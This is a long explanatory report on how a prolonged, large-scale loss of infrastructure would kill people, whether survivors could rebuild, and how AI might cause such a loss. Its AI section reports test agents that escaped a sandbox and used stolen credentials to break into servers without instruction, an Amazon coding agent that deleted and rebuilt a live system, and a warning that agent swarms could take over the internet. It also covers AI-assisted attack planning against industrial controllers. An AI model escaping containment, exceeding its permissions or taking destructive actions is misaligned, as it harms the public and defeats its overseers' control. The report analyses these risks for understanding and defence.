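After a GCIL, small farmers and herders would still have some food of their own, but most city dwellers would depend on stocks and deliveries. Nobody knows how many of them would die, but researchers have measured the deaths in several shorter blackouts.

### Deaths in four blackouts

Doctors rarely mention a power cut on a death certificate. If someone's heart fails on the stairs because the lift has stopped, the doctor records heart disease. Researchers therefore estimate excess deaths by using other years to work out how many people would normally have died, then subtracting that from the number who did.

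| Blackout | Time without power | Excess deaths (95 per cent range) | Per million residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | About 90 | 11 |
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 (28 to 300) | 3 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 702 (426 to 978) | 24 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | 84 days for the average household by the end of 2017 | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) | 900 |

Anderson and Bell, in *Lights Out*, fitted a model to New York's daily deaths from 1987 to 2005, allowing for weather, season and day of the week. During the August 2003 blackout, accidental deaths rose by 122 per cent and other deaths by 25 per cent. Deaths then stayed slightly above normal for the rest of August. They would have dropped below normal if the blackout had killed only people who were about to die anyway.

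The evidence from Spain is weaker. *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout* (Konstantinoudis and Riou, 2026) reports 167 excess deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, mostly among women aged 85 or over. The estimate comes from the most accurate of three models trained on deaths in 22 regions from 2010 to 2024. The study found no clear excess in Portugal, or in Spain over the whole week, perhaps because some very frail people died only a few days early.

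An earlier paper, *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez et al., 2025), estimated 147 excess deaths over three days, with a range from 35 fewer deaths than normal to 330 more. Spain had seen similar rises in years without a blackout. Officials had confirmed only seven deaths in Spain and one in Portugal.

In Texas, the blackout came during a severe freeze. The state's final count was 246 deaths, almost two-thirds of them from hypothermia (Svitek, 2022). BuzzFeed News (2021) compared deaths from causes other than COVID-19 with the trend from 2015 to 2019 and estimated 702 excess deaths in one week. Neighbouring states had the same storm without widespread outages and showed no such spike (KUT, 2021). This suggests that the loss of heating killed many people who would otherwise have survived the cold.

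Studies of nursing homes support that interpretation, because they compare homes that went through the same storm. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017, residents of homes that lost power were about 25 per cent more likely to die within a week than residents of other homes, and about 10 per cent more likely to die within 30 days.

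### Why the estimates for Puerto Rico differ

Published figures for Hurricane Maria run from 64 deaths to 4,645.

| Method | Period after the storm | Deaths (95 per cent range) |
|---|---|---|
| Death certificates that blamed the hurricane | To late December 2017 | 64 |
| Registered deaths, compared with early September | To the end of October | 822 (605 to 1,039) |
| Survey of 3,299 households | To the end of December | 4,645 (793 to 8,498) |
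| Registered deaths, ignoring emigration | To the end of February | 1,191 (836 to 1,544) |
| Registered deaths, allowing for emigration | To the end of February | 2,975 (2,658 to 3,290) |

The lowest death count for Hurricane María left out almost everyone who died because a clinic had closed or a machine had no power. Many doctors did not know how to certify such deaths, and some feared legal liability, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*.

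The highest figure comes from a small sample. The households that Kishore and colleagues surveyed reported only 38 deaths, each representing roughly 350 deaths on the island. A handful more or fewer would have changed the total by well over a thousand, which is why the range is so wide.

The last two rows use the same death records but differ in how they account for emigration. The university estimated that the population fell by about 8 per cent in five months. A smaller population should have fewer deaths, so the same number of actual deaths implies a larger excess. Puerto Rico's government adopted 2,975 as the official toll.

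Rolke (2020) considers that figure too high in *So, how many did die due to Maria?*. The model expected 2,318 deaths in December 2017, but 2,854 people had died in December 2016. For the model to be right, the population would have had to shrink by about 20 per cent, or by 14 per cent if the comparison is with the average December of 2013–16. Rolke, who co-wrote a rival estimate of about 1,300 to 1,450, also reports that an error in the airline passenger data added about 300 deaths to the higher figure. The true toll was probably between 1,200 and 3,500, at least 18 times the first official count.

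### From days to a year

New York's 90 deaths and Puerto Rico's official toll both come to about 11 deaths per million people for each day without power. At that rate, a year-long blackout would kill 0.4 per cent of the population, or about 1.4 million Americans.

The real number would almost certainly be much higher. In all four blackouts, food, fuel and medicines kept arriving from places that had power. Hunger also doesn't kill at a steady rate. Once stocks have run out, a large part of the population can reach the limit of survival within a month or two. Measurements from the first week, or even from Puerto Rico's first winter, can't show how many people that would be.

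### The claim that 90 per cent of Americans would die

The most widely quoted forecast, that an electromagnetic pulse attack on the United States would leave 90 per cent of Americans dead within a year, began with a novel. At a congressional hearing on 10 July 2008, Representative Roscoe Bartlett described *One Second After*, a then unpublished thriller by William Forstchen in which this happens. He asked William Graham, who chaired the EMP Commission, whether it was realistic. Graham replied that it was "in the correct range", according to the transcript, the House Armed Services Committee's *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack* (2009).

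Graham's reason was that most Americans no longer provide their own food, and that about 30 million people, a tenth of the population, could probably survive in "a basically rural economy". Neither of them cited a model or a calculation.

People then repeated the number without saying where it came from. According to Power Magazine's *Expert*, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told a Senate committee in 2015 that one estimate put the deaths at two-thirds of the population and another at 90 per cent. He also referred the senators to the commission's 2008 report. The Washington Examiner's *New worries about apocalyptic EMP attacks give congressional committee fresh life* (2017) traced the claim to the exchange about the novel. Another commissioner, Lowell Wood, spoke of "tens of millions, perhaps a great deal more", according to The National Interest's *Millions of Americans Could Die*.

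For 90 per cent to die within a year, several things would have to be true together:

- The pulse destroys large transformers across the whole country, and replacements take more than a year. Engineers dispute this, as the debate between the commission and EPRI showed.
- Cities have about three days' food, and hardly any more reaches them.
- Little help comes from abroad.
- The land can feed only about 30 million people without electricity.

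The last assumption looks too pessimistic. Thirty million is close to the American population of 1860. By 1900 the country had 76 million people and exported grain, with almost no tractors and hardly any electricity on farms. Today's population lacks those farmers' working horses, coal-fired railways and lifelong experience, but has much higher-yielding crops.

The three-day figure, like the "nine meals" slogan, leaves out most of the food the country holds. Richards (2025), in *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*, calculated that American stocks could feed everyone for 21 to 22 months in September, when they are lowest, and for almost 70 months in December, after the maize and soybean harvests. People would have to live on 2,100 kilocalories a day, waste little and eat the grain that now goes to animals and biofuel. Richards also assumes that industry still works, so these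 figures show how much food exists, not how much would reach people.

Moving the grain would take little fuel. At 25 lorry loads a day per million people, 340 million Americans would need about 8,500 loads a day. If each lorry made a 2,000-kilometre round trip, the fleet would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day, roughly 1 per cent of what the country normally uses. Existing diesel stocks could cover that for years. As with diesel for hospitals, the hard part would be distributing it.

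Medical dependence alone can't explain the forecast either. Fewer than 3 million Americans, less than 1 per cent of the population, are on dialysis or have type 1 diabetes. Most of the predicted deaths would have to come from hunger, dirty water, infection or violence.

The siege of Leningrad from 1941 to 1944 shows what can happen when an industrial city loses most of its supplies. German and Finnish forces cut off about 2.5 million civilians. In the first winter, most homes had no electricity, heating or running water, and the daily bread ration for many people fell to 125 grams. Roughly 800,000 civilians died, about a third. Some food reached the city across a frozen lake, and more than a million people eventually left. A city with no deliveries at all would have done worse, although Leningrad was also under bombardment.

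A year without power across the whole United States, with no outside help, could plausibly kill tens of millions of people. For 90 per cent of the population to die, the distribution of existing food would have to fail almost completely, and nobody has published a calculation that shows why it would.

### Would people help one another or fight?

Sociologists who study disasters have mostly found that people tend to cooperate afterwards, unlike the neighbours in novels about collapse, who usually turn on one another within days. Thomas Drabek and David McEntire reviewed this research in 2003 and also concluded that looting is uncommon. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, news reports described murders and gang violence in the New Orleans Superdome, where thousands of people had taken shelter. Officials later found six bodies there, and none was a murder victim.

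Blackouts and disasters sometimes lead to disorder. During New York's blackout of July 1977, crowds damaged more than 1,600 shops and police arrested over 3,700 people, whereas the much larger blackout of 2003 was mostly peaceful. Unemployment, distrust of the police and the state of the city in 1977 probably mattered more than the darkness. After the Chilean earthquake of February 2010, people looted supermarkets in Concepción within about a day, and the government sent in troops.

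However, almost all of this evidence comes from disasters in which people expected help. Famines are a better guide to what happens when no help arrives. The anthropologist Robert Dirks reviewed many of them in 1980 and found that people share more than usual at first. As hunger continues, they stop feeding friends and distant relatives and begin to hide food. Near the end, even members of the same household may stop sharing with each other. Starving people become weak and apathetic, so large riots tend to come early.

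Leningrad fits this pattern. Many people shared food with their families until they died, but others stole ration cards, and police had arrested about 2,000 people for cannibalism by the end of 1942. The authorities kept control because they had armed police and controlled the bread supply. In a GCIL, much would depend on whether governments could still give their soldiers and police food as wages. If they couldn't, armed groups might seize the stores, as soldiers did in Tigray.

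Disaster research is therefore a good reason to expect people to cooperate in the first days, when they could organise rationing. It can't rule out widespread violence after several months of hunger.

### Why collapse would probably not cause extinction

Even a catastrophe that killed most people could leave enough survivors to continue the species. In 2020, Luisa Rodriguez, a researcher funded by the Forethought Foundation, examined whether a collapse would lead fairly directly to extinction within about a generation. She defined collapse as the failure of nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government systems for more than six months.

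| What happens first | Survivors at the start | Rodriguez's judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills 50 per cent of people; no damage to infrastructure or climate | 4 billion | Exceedingly unlikely |
| A nuclear war kills 90 per cent, damages infrastructure and cools the climate | 800 million | Very unlikely |
| War, worse cooling and biological weapons kill 99.99 per cent | 800,000 | Fairly unlikely |

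A GCIL would most resemble the pandemic case, except that everyone would be alive at the start, so people would use up the stocks faster.

Rodriguez borrows the term "grace period" from the science writer Lewis Dartnell for the time when survivors live on leftover goods. She estimates that these goods would last billions of people only several months to a year. She expects violent competition to follow, until the remaining stocks can support those still alive. A much smaller population could then live on them for a year to a decade.

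During that time, people could learn to farm, fish and find clean water. They would start with knives, lighters, plastic sheets, rope, salt and books. Rodriguez found that a popular survival manual included almost all the techniques that several failed European expeditions had lacked.

Many people already know how to grow their own food. Rodriguez estimates that there are 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers. Even if a pandemic killed half of them and only a tenth of the survivors could still get what they needed to farm, more than 50 million could continue.

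### How few people would be enough

A minimum viable population is the smallest group likely to survive over the long term. Rodriguez uses 100 to 1,000 people, provided that there are enough of both sexes. The main concern behind this range is inbreeding. A population of N breeding adults loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variety in each generation, so after t generations it keeps:

(1 − 1/(2N))^t

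A population with 50 breeding adults loses about 10 per cent of its genetic diversity over ten generations, or roughly 250 years, while one with 500 loses only 1 per cent. A small population is more vulnerable but won't necessarily die out. Rodriguez cites Ashkenazi Jews, about 10 million people today, who descend from roughly 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly.

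This shows that people can overcome a genetic bottleneck, but not that 350 people could survive alone, because those founders lived in medieval towns and traded with their neighbours. Bad harvests and epidemics can also wipe out a small, genetically healthy group. The Norse settlements in Greenland had perhaps 2,000 people and disappeared in the fifteenth century. In 2007, Lochran Traill and colleagues compared published estimates of the smallest population likely to survive for 212 species. Many of the estimates allowed for such disasters, and the median was about 4,200 individuals.

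Either figure is tiny beside the number of likely survivors, who would also live in many separate places. If each of n groups has a chance q of dying out, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is:

q^n

If 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than survival only once the initial catastrophe has cut the population to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

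### Objections to the argument

The calculation depends heavily on the groups surviving or dying out independently of each other, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Suppose there is also a 2 per cent chance of something that kills every group, such as a new disease that travellers carry everywhere. The chance of extinction is then just over 2 per cent with 800 groups and still 2 per cent with 8,000, because having more groups protects only against local disasters.

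A GCIL would put many nuclear reactors at risk of meltdown at once. A reactor's fuel needs cooling for years after shutdown, and the emergency pumps at many plants depend on diesel generators. Three reactors at Fukushima in Japan melted down in 2011 after a tsunami disabled their backup power. Most of the world's roughly 440 power reactors are in the northern hemisphere, and Australia has no power reactors, only one research reactor. The Chernobyl accident contaminated an area equal to about 2 per cent of Australia, and most of that area was not immediately deadly. Meltdowns could therefore kill many people and ruin farmland without making the whole world uninhabitable.

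Another objection is that survival skills are harder to learn than a manual suggests. Henrich describes fit, well-supplied European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. More than 100 men died on John Franklin's Arctic expedition of 1845 because they didn't know how to hunt as the Inuit did. This is a serious problem for people fleeing cities, but it hardly affects farmers who stay on their own land.

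Rodriguez also acknowledges that the research behind the argument is limited. She spent five to ten hours on whether people could survive without industrial systems, and one to two hours on conflict. Her estimate of the grace period assumes that food doesn't spoil before people eat it. But errors in this work would have to be enormous to change the result, because they affect whether tens or hundreds of millions of people survive, and humanity would go extinct only if almost nobody survived.

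The narrow question may matter more. Rodriguez leaves out a second catastrophe that strikes a weakened population, and centuries of stagnation that end in extinction. She also leaves out an enemy that hunts down survivors, which is a different danger from collapse.

Humanity could survive even if almost everyone now alive died. In Rodriguez's mildest case, a pandemic leaves 4 billion people alive, and she considers extinction exceedingly unlikely. Yet her best guess is that, if civilisation did collapse, violence and hunger would reduce those 4 billion to between 10 and 100 million, killing at least 97 per cent of them. These numbers are very uncertain, and she allows that hundreds of millions or even a few billion might survive. If 1 per cent of today's population survived a GCIL, about 83 million people would be left, more than lived on Earth 3,000 years ago, and more than 8 billion would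 have died.

### Could survivors rebuild industry?

Survivors would start with advantages that no earlier society had. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord points to the knowledge and materials they would inherit, and notes that civilisation arose independently in several parts of the world. William MacAskill, another philosopher, is also fairly optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Dartnell's *The Knowledge* (2014) describes how to restart farming, chemistry and engineering from basic principles. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research and MacAskill advised on it, so their views are not independent of hers.

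Crops may be the most valuable thing survivors would inherit. Farmers spent thousands of years turning teosinte, a grass with a few hard seeds, into maize. Seed saved from hybrid maize grows into weaker plants, but even these yield far more than teosinte. Survivors would have to save enough seed to plant instead of eating it all in the first winter.

Metal would be easier to get than it was in the eighteenth century. Copper ore mined today often contains less than 1 per cent copper, while the wire in an abandoned city's cables is nearly pure copper. Aluminium melts at 660°C, which a charcoal fire can reach, and recycling it takes about 5 per cent of the energy needed to make it from ore. Smiths can forge scrap steel at around 1,000°C.

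Fuel is a harder problem. Britain industrialised with coal near the surface, but miners there and elsewhere have taken most of the easiest seams. Large open-cast mines still expose thick seams in places such as Wyoming and southeastern Australia, though the pits can flood without pumps. MacAskill worries about the depletion of easily mined coal and treats coal left in the ground as a kind of insurance. Oil would be harder to get than coal, because most of what remains needs deep drilling and complicated equipment.

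Charcoal can replace coal in ironmaking, as it still does in parts of Brazil. Making a tonne of iron takes roughly a tonne of charcoal. That much charcoal requires about 5 tonnes of dry wood, roughly what 1 hectare of managed woodland grows in a year. At that rate, matching the world's steel output in the late 1920s, 100 million tonnes a year, would take about 100 million hectares, or 2.5 per cent of the world's forests. Matching today's output of 1.9 billion tonnes would take almost half of them. Wood could support an industrial society, but only one smaller than today's. Dartnell reaches a similar conclusion and expects industrialising without coal to be slow and difficult.

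Survivors of a GCIL might not need to repeat the Industrial Revolution. Dams, turbines, workshops and many engineers would still exist, and the grids of the 1950s worked without computers. A town near a hydroelectric plant could have some power within weeks or months if its workers had food. After the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945, engineers restored power to part of the city the next day and to all the remaining homes by the end of November, though they had outside help.

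That advantage would shrink with time. Petrol goes stale within a year or so, damp ruins idle machines, and people who know how to run them die. Paper books can last for centuries in a dry building, but most recent technical knowledge is on computers, and much of the rest is in specialists' heads. Microchips would probably be among the last things to return, because making them requires extremely pure materials and equipment that only a few companies supply.

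Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at the University of Cambridge, is much less hopeful. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp argues that many ancient collapses left ordinary people healthier, because they could return to farming and no longer had to support a ruling class. Kemp has compared civilisation to a ladder whose rungs fall away as people climb, and thinks a modern collapse would be worse because few people can produce their own food, states have nuclear weapons and the climate is changing faster.

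The comparison fits fuel and farming skills well, but it fits metals and crops badly, since those are easier to obtain than they were two centuries ago. Farming began independently in many places, but industrialisation began only once and then spread, so nobody knows how likely it was. Recovery can be slow even when the knowledge survives nearby. After Roman rule in Britain ended in the early fifth century, potters there stopped using the wheel for almost 300 years, although potters across the Channel still had it.

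## How AI could cause a loss of infrastructure

AI could contribute to a GCIL, or to a smaller loss, in four ways. People could use it to attack control systems with less time and skill than they need now. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, could attack these systems without anyone telling them to. AI that operates a power grid or a waterworks could make a bad decision. Finally, a government could switch off networks or data centres to stop an AI that nobody could control, and the shutdown would cut people off from money, food and medical care.

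Most of the evidence so far concerns people using AI. It includes many break-ins and attempted break-ins, but no long blackout.

### The attacks on American water systems

On 26 and 27 July 2026, hackers attacked more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. Cybersecurity Dive's *What we know so far about the hacking campaign* (2026) reports that the attacks affected utilities in at least 12 states, and that some utilities lost water pressure or had flooding. Clayton County, near Atlanta, told customers to boil their water and restored service within a few hours.

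A pump stopped at the treatment plant in Braham, Minnesota. The town's roughly 1,700 residents drew on a storage tank for the couple of hours it took workers to switch the pump to manual control, according to NPR's *Are hacks of U.S. water facilities a new front*. TechRadar notes that such a repair requires staff who can run a plant without its automation.

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) later counted more than 100 water systems attacked that month, according to SC Media's *Over 100 US water utilities had cyberattacks in July, says CISA*. That was fewer than one in a thousand of the country's more than 150,000 drinking-water and wastewater systems. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA found no significant disruption to water service. But Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company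 Dragos, told NPR he could not recall another time when attackers had affected operations at so many targets at once.

American officials suspect Iran, which has been at war with the United States since February. In April the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 2026) had already warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers had disrupted equipment at some water systems. The attackers mostly chose small utilities that had connected controllers to the internet and kept the default passwords. Dragos's head of intelligence described these utilities to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) as "very low-hanging fruit".

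No public evidence shows that the July attackers used AI. Many people assume they did because, three weeks later, US agencies warned about AI-written tools aimed at the same kind of equipment. *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) discusses the July attackers and the warning together. It also cites a *Telegraph* report that Iranian-backed hackers had caused a four-day shutdown at a British power plant at about the same time. Britain's wider power supply was unaffected, and the type of plant is not public.

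### AI-written tools and automated campaigns

In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (19 August 2026), the NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA warned that hackers were using AI to write programs that attack Siemens controllers and look like ordinary monitoring software. The hackers were targeting factories, energy and water companies, and the food and chemical industries. According to the agencies, AI greatly reduces the time and expertise needed to build such tools, although the tools exploit weaknesses that were already public.

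The agencies judged that the hackers were probably exploring their targets and preparing for later disruption. According to Greig (2026), in *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools*, the agencies reported no blackout or water failure caused by the tools and did not name the attackers. This is good evidence that attackers use AI against industrial equipment, but it doesn't show how much damage they could do.

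On 5 December the FBI described more automated attacks, in which AI agents carry out several stages of a break-in, from examining a target to copying its data. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) reports that these attacks had begun by October and had targets in several critical infrastructure sectors worldwide. The term "super intelligence" follows a presidential order telling agencies to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026). It doesn't mean that the attackers have anything beyond current AI.

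People still choose the targets and supervise the agents, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026). The FBI names no victims and gives no number of incidents. One of the tools was released in July as free software for testing an organisation's own security, and attackers were misusing it within weeks. The main download site removed it in October. One count found 8,427 control pages for the tool online between June and November, and about 90 per cent of them first appeared after the removal. Some of those pages belong to legitimate researchers. The figures suggest that removing such a tool from one website does little once people have copies.

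### A test of attack planning

Frenos, a company that tests the security of industrial systems, tried to measure how well AI could plan an attack on one. Its researchers gave ten AI models information about possible targets and asked them to plan the steps towards a particular goal. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests, including 2,520 attempts at a complete attack plan.

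| Models | Complete plans that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Best three | About 90% |
| Three others that the researchers placed at the frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Best foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Best US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, so its developer can't cut off a user who misuses it. If the attempts were split evenly, each model made about 250, and chance would shift a score by only about 4 to 6 percentage points, so the differences between the models are too large to be due to chance. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't repeat the test or check whether the low scorers lacked the ability or often refused to help.

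The test measured how well the models planned with information they were given. No model attacked a working plant, where it would have had to find that information itself and deal with alarms, unfamiliar equipment and staff. Frenos also sells industrial security testing, so it gains from alarming results. However, the researchers used fairly simple software to guide the models, and they think a better version would have raised the scores. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes an earlier report that Anthropic's Claude could help hackers develop strategies against controllers used by water utilities.

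### From a break-in to a long blackout

A successful break-in is only the start of a long sequence. To cause a blackout lasting weeks or months, an attacker would have to:

1. enter a computer, often in an office;
2. reach the network that controls the equipment;
3. learn how that particular plant works;
4. interrupt supply in spite of safety devices and staff;
5. do so at enough sites at once to black out a region;
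6. keep the power off, either by destroying equipment that takes months to replace or by defeating repeated attempts to restart the grid.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of success at each of the six steps. The chance of completing all six is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6 per cent. If AI raises the chance to 90 per cent at the first three steps and doesn't help with the others, the total is 0.9³ × 0.5³, or about 9 per cent, almost six times as high. AI also makes it easy to try the early steps against thousands of targets. The real chances are unknown, and they depend on one another, because an attacker who can get through one difficult step is probably good at the next.

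Attackers used to need a long time to learn how a plant works. The hackers who cut power in Ukraine in 2015 had first spent more than six months inside the power companies' networks, Robert M. Lee told Deloitte, a consultancy. They then turned off the power using the same functions operators use every day. AI could shorten that preparation by reading manuals and network records much faster than people can.

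Three attacks on European energy companies show what skilled hackers have been able to do. Investigators attributed the first two to a unit of Russian military intelligence.

| Attack | What stopped | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 23 December 2015 | Power to about 225,000 customers of three regional companies | Up to six hours |
| Ukraine, 17 December 2016 | One transmission substation near Kyiv, supplying about a fifth of the city's demand | A little over an hour |
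| Poland, 29 December 2025 | Remote monitoring and control at more than 30 wind and solar sites | Power and heat never stopped, but some controllers needed replacing |

In 2015, the hackers also wiped computers and disabled devices that operators needed to control substations remotely. Crews restored power by hand within hours, but the companies were still running some equipment manually more than two months later. A digital attack can therefore leave a grid weakened long after power returns.

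The 2016 attack was more ambitious. The hackers had written software that could operate the substation's switches automatically. In 2019 Joe Slowik, then at Dragos, argued that they had also meant to disable protective equipment so that the substation might suffer physical damage when engineers restored power, but that part of the attack failed.

In Poland the hackers damaged controllers at the wind and solar sites, but the sites kept generating. They also tried to wipe computers at a large plant that supplies heat to almost half a million people, but security software stopped them. Investigators agree that the attack came from Russia but disagree about which group was responsible. The attack was one of the first large ones on small, scattered power plants, which are often less well protected than big power stations. Disconnecting many of them at once could disturb a grid, as the loss of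 solar plants did in Spain.

Digital commands can destroy heavy machinery. In 2007, engineers at Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator this way in a test. But an attacker would have to do something similar at many plants, which have different equipment and some protective devices that cannot be reached over a network. Attacking many sites is easier when they use the same standard products, as the attacks on refrigeration in about 700 French shops showed. Large transformers have few moving parts, so they are harder than generators to damage by command.

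Ukraine's experience since 2022 is perhaps the best evidence of how hard the sixth step is. Russia has some of the world's most capable hackers and a strong reason to keep Ukraine without power, yet missiles and drones have caused almost all the lasting damage to the grid. Russia would probably not have fired so many missiles at transformers if hackers could easily have destroyed hundreds of them.

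However, an attack could cause a longer outage than those in the table without destroying equipment. Portugal took almost 12 hours to restore its transmission grid in 2025, although the grid was undamaged and its operators had working computers. William Banks, a law professor quoted in Skinner's article on a doomsday cyberattack, expects a successful attack on part of the American grid to leave customers without power for days or weeks. His judgement is plausible if attackers disabled several control rooms at once. A cyberattack that left a continent without power for a year would have to do much more damage than any has done so far.

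### Agents that attack without instruction

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a closed test environment and got onto the internet. They used stolen credentials to break into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a separate incident, OpenAI's agents exchanged messages on a public wiki (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

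The agents attacked Hugging Face during a hacking test, though nobody had told them to. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally block such behaviour. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, blames very lax security around the test. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, calls the incident negligence. They may well be right, but an attack that began with a careless test would do just as much harm to a hospital or a waterworks.

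Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, saw the incident as a sign of a much larger danger. In an essay published on 12 September, he warned that a swarm of agents could turn the whole internet into a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one controller) within 6 to 12 months, at a cost of perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars. His warning concerned a more capable version of the agents that attacked Hugging Face (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’*).

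*Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that many security specialists were unconvinced, and that several objected to the lack of detail about how a takeover would happen. Numa Dhamani of iVerify called a takeover nearly impossible because the internet consists of so many different networks and technologies.

Rob T. Lee, then of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, raised a more specific objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner little because it runs on other people's devices, but a swarm of agents needs powerful computers. Lee called this dependence "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". A company that sells access to a model can notice the activity and cut it off. An attacker with an open-weight model avoids that control but still has to pay for the computers.

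Rob T. Lee is easily confused with Robert M. Lee of Dragos, especially since Dragos hired Rob T. Lee in November as its first chief AI officer (Dragos, 2026). Robert M. Lee has warned mainly about attackers who patiently study industrial equipment, which is a different danger from a sudden takeover of the whole internet.

An AI's need for computers is a good but limited objection to Amodei's scenario. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, told Ortutay that an agent could rent computers elsewhere with money it had obtained and then spread. A provider could close the account, but only after someone noticed. John Thickstun of Cornell University replied that the most capable models need huge data centres and that few places in the world could host them. His argument will probably weaken as smaller models keep improving.

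Agents could also do a lot of harm without controlling the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel pointed out that compromising a few widely used software suppliers could have a global effect. An attacker who did this and wanted to prevent recovery could do more damage than the faulty CrowdStrike update did by accident in 2024.

An agent that controlled millions of office computers would still have to complete most of the steps between a break-in and a long blackout. Amodei's warning is therefore more plausible as a forecast of a severe digital outage than of a GCIL. No such takeover has happened in the first two of the 6 to 12 months he gave, but it is too early to tell whether he was wrong.

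### Faults in AI that runs equipment

Utilities have used simple automation for decades, but AI can now make decisions that engineers did not write out in advance. Google has let AI control the cooling in some of its data centres since 2018. Engineers set limits on what it may do, and staff can switch back to the ordinary controls. Grid companies mostly use AI for forecasting and advice.

There are few public examples of AI faults affecting infrastructure, and none caused a long outage. In December 2025 a power cut hit about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis had handled single junctions where the lights had failed, but not hundreds at the same time. They could treat such a junction as a four-way stop, but often sent remote staff a request for confirmation first. During the power cut these requests piled up, and some cars blocked the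 road.

That month, according to a later *Financial Times* report, an AI coding agent at Amazon deleted and rebuilt part of a computer system, interrupting one cloud service for 13 hours. Amazon blamed the employee who had given the agent too many permissions. A person with the same permissions could have made the same mistake, but an agent can act before anyone has time to object.

Shared AI models could also turn small errors into large ones. Suppose that ten grid operators each underestimate the next day's demand by 500 MW because they all use the same forecasting model. Together they are short by:

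10 × 500 = 5,000 MW

If each used a different model, and their errors of about 500 MW were independent, some would overestimate while others underestimated. The typical combined error would be:

√10 × 500 ≈ 1,600 MW

Continental Europe keeps 3,000 MW of fast reserves for sudden losses, enough for the second case but not the first. Operators would probably see a forecasting error building up and call on slower reserves, but they would not have time to do so if a fault appeared within seconds.

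In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, Robert M. Lee (2026) argues that industry is adopting AI faster than it is learning to monitor its control systems. Without good monitoring, staff might not be able to tell an AI fault from a cyberattack or a broken sensor. Lee's company sells such monitoring, but L3Harris engineers had the same problem without any AI when they spent hours looking for the source of November's air traffic failure. In December 2025, cybersecurity agencies from several countries advised operators to keep people in charge of important decisions and not to let language models make safety decisions.

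The consultancy Gartner predicted in February 2026 that a badly configured AI system would shut down critical infrastructure in a G20 country by 2028. This is an opinion that nobody can check against past rates, because this type of failure has hardly any history. A utility can limit the danger by restricting the AI to a narrow range of settings and keeping separate safety devices that the AI can't override.

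### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased AI models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had informed the US government first, and they are withholding their methods and the names of the affected algorithms.

The companies see no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards, which were designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms now in use. The agency also saw no immediate threat. According to Bloomingbit,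 which cited the *Financial Times*, the findings do not break RSA-2048, which banks use widely.

Infrastructure depends on cryptography to keep messages secret and, even more, to prove who sent them. When a manufacturer issues new software for a controller, the controller can check a digital signature before installing it. If an attacker could forge that signature, many machines might accept harmful software as genuine. This could cause a common-mode failure like the CrowdStrike outage, but the attacker would have designed it to be hard to repair.

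Many older controllers accept commands without checking any signature, so broken cryptography wouldn't make them easier to attack. The July attackers used default passwords. Broken cryptography would do more harm to newer equipment, and replacing that equipment's cryptography will be slow. A phone or browser can be updated overnight, but some industrial equipment stays in service for 20 years or more and can't run the new algorithms.

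### What AI does for defenders

Defenders can use the same abilities to find and repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held a competition that ended in August 2025, in which automated systems searched software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The finalists found 54 and repaired 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Current models are much more capable than those the finalists used.

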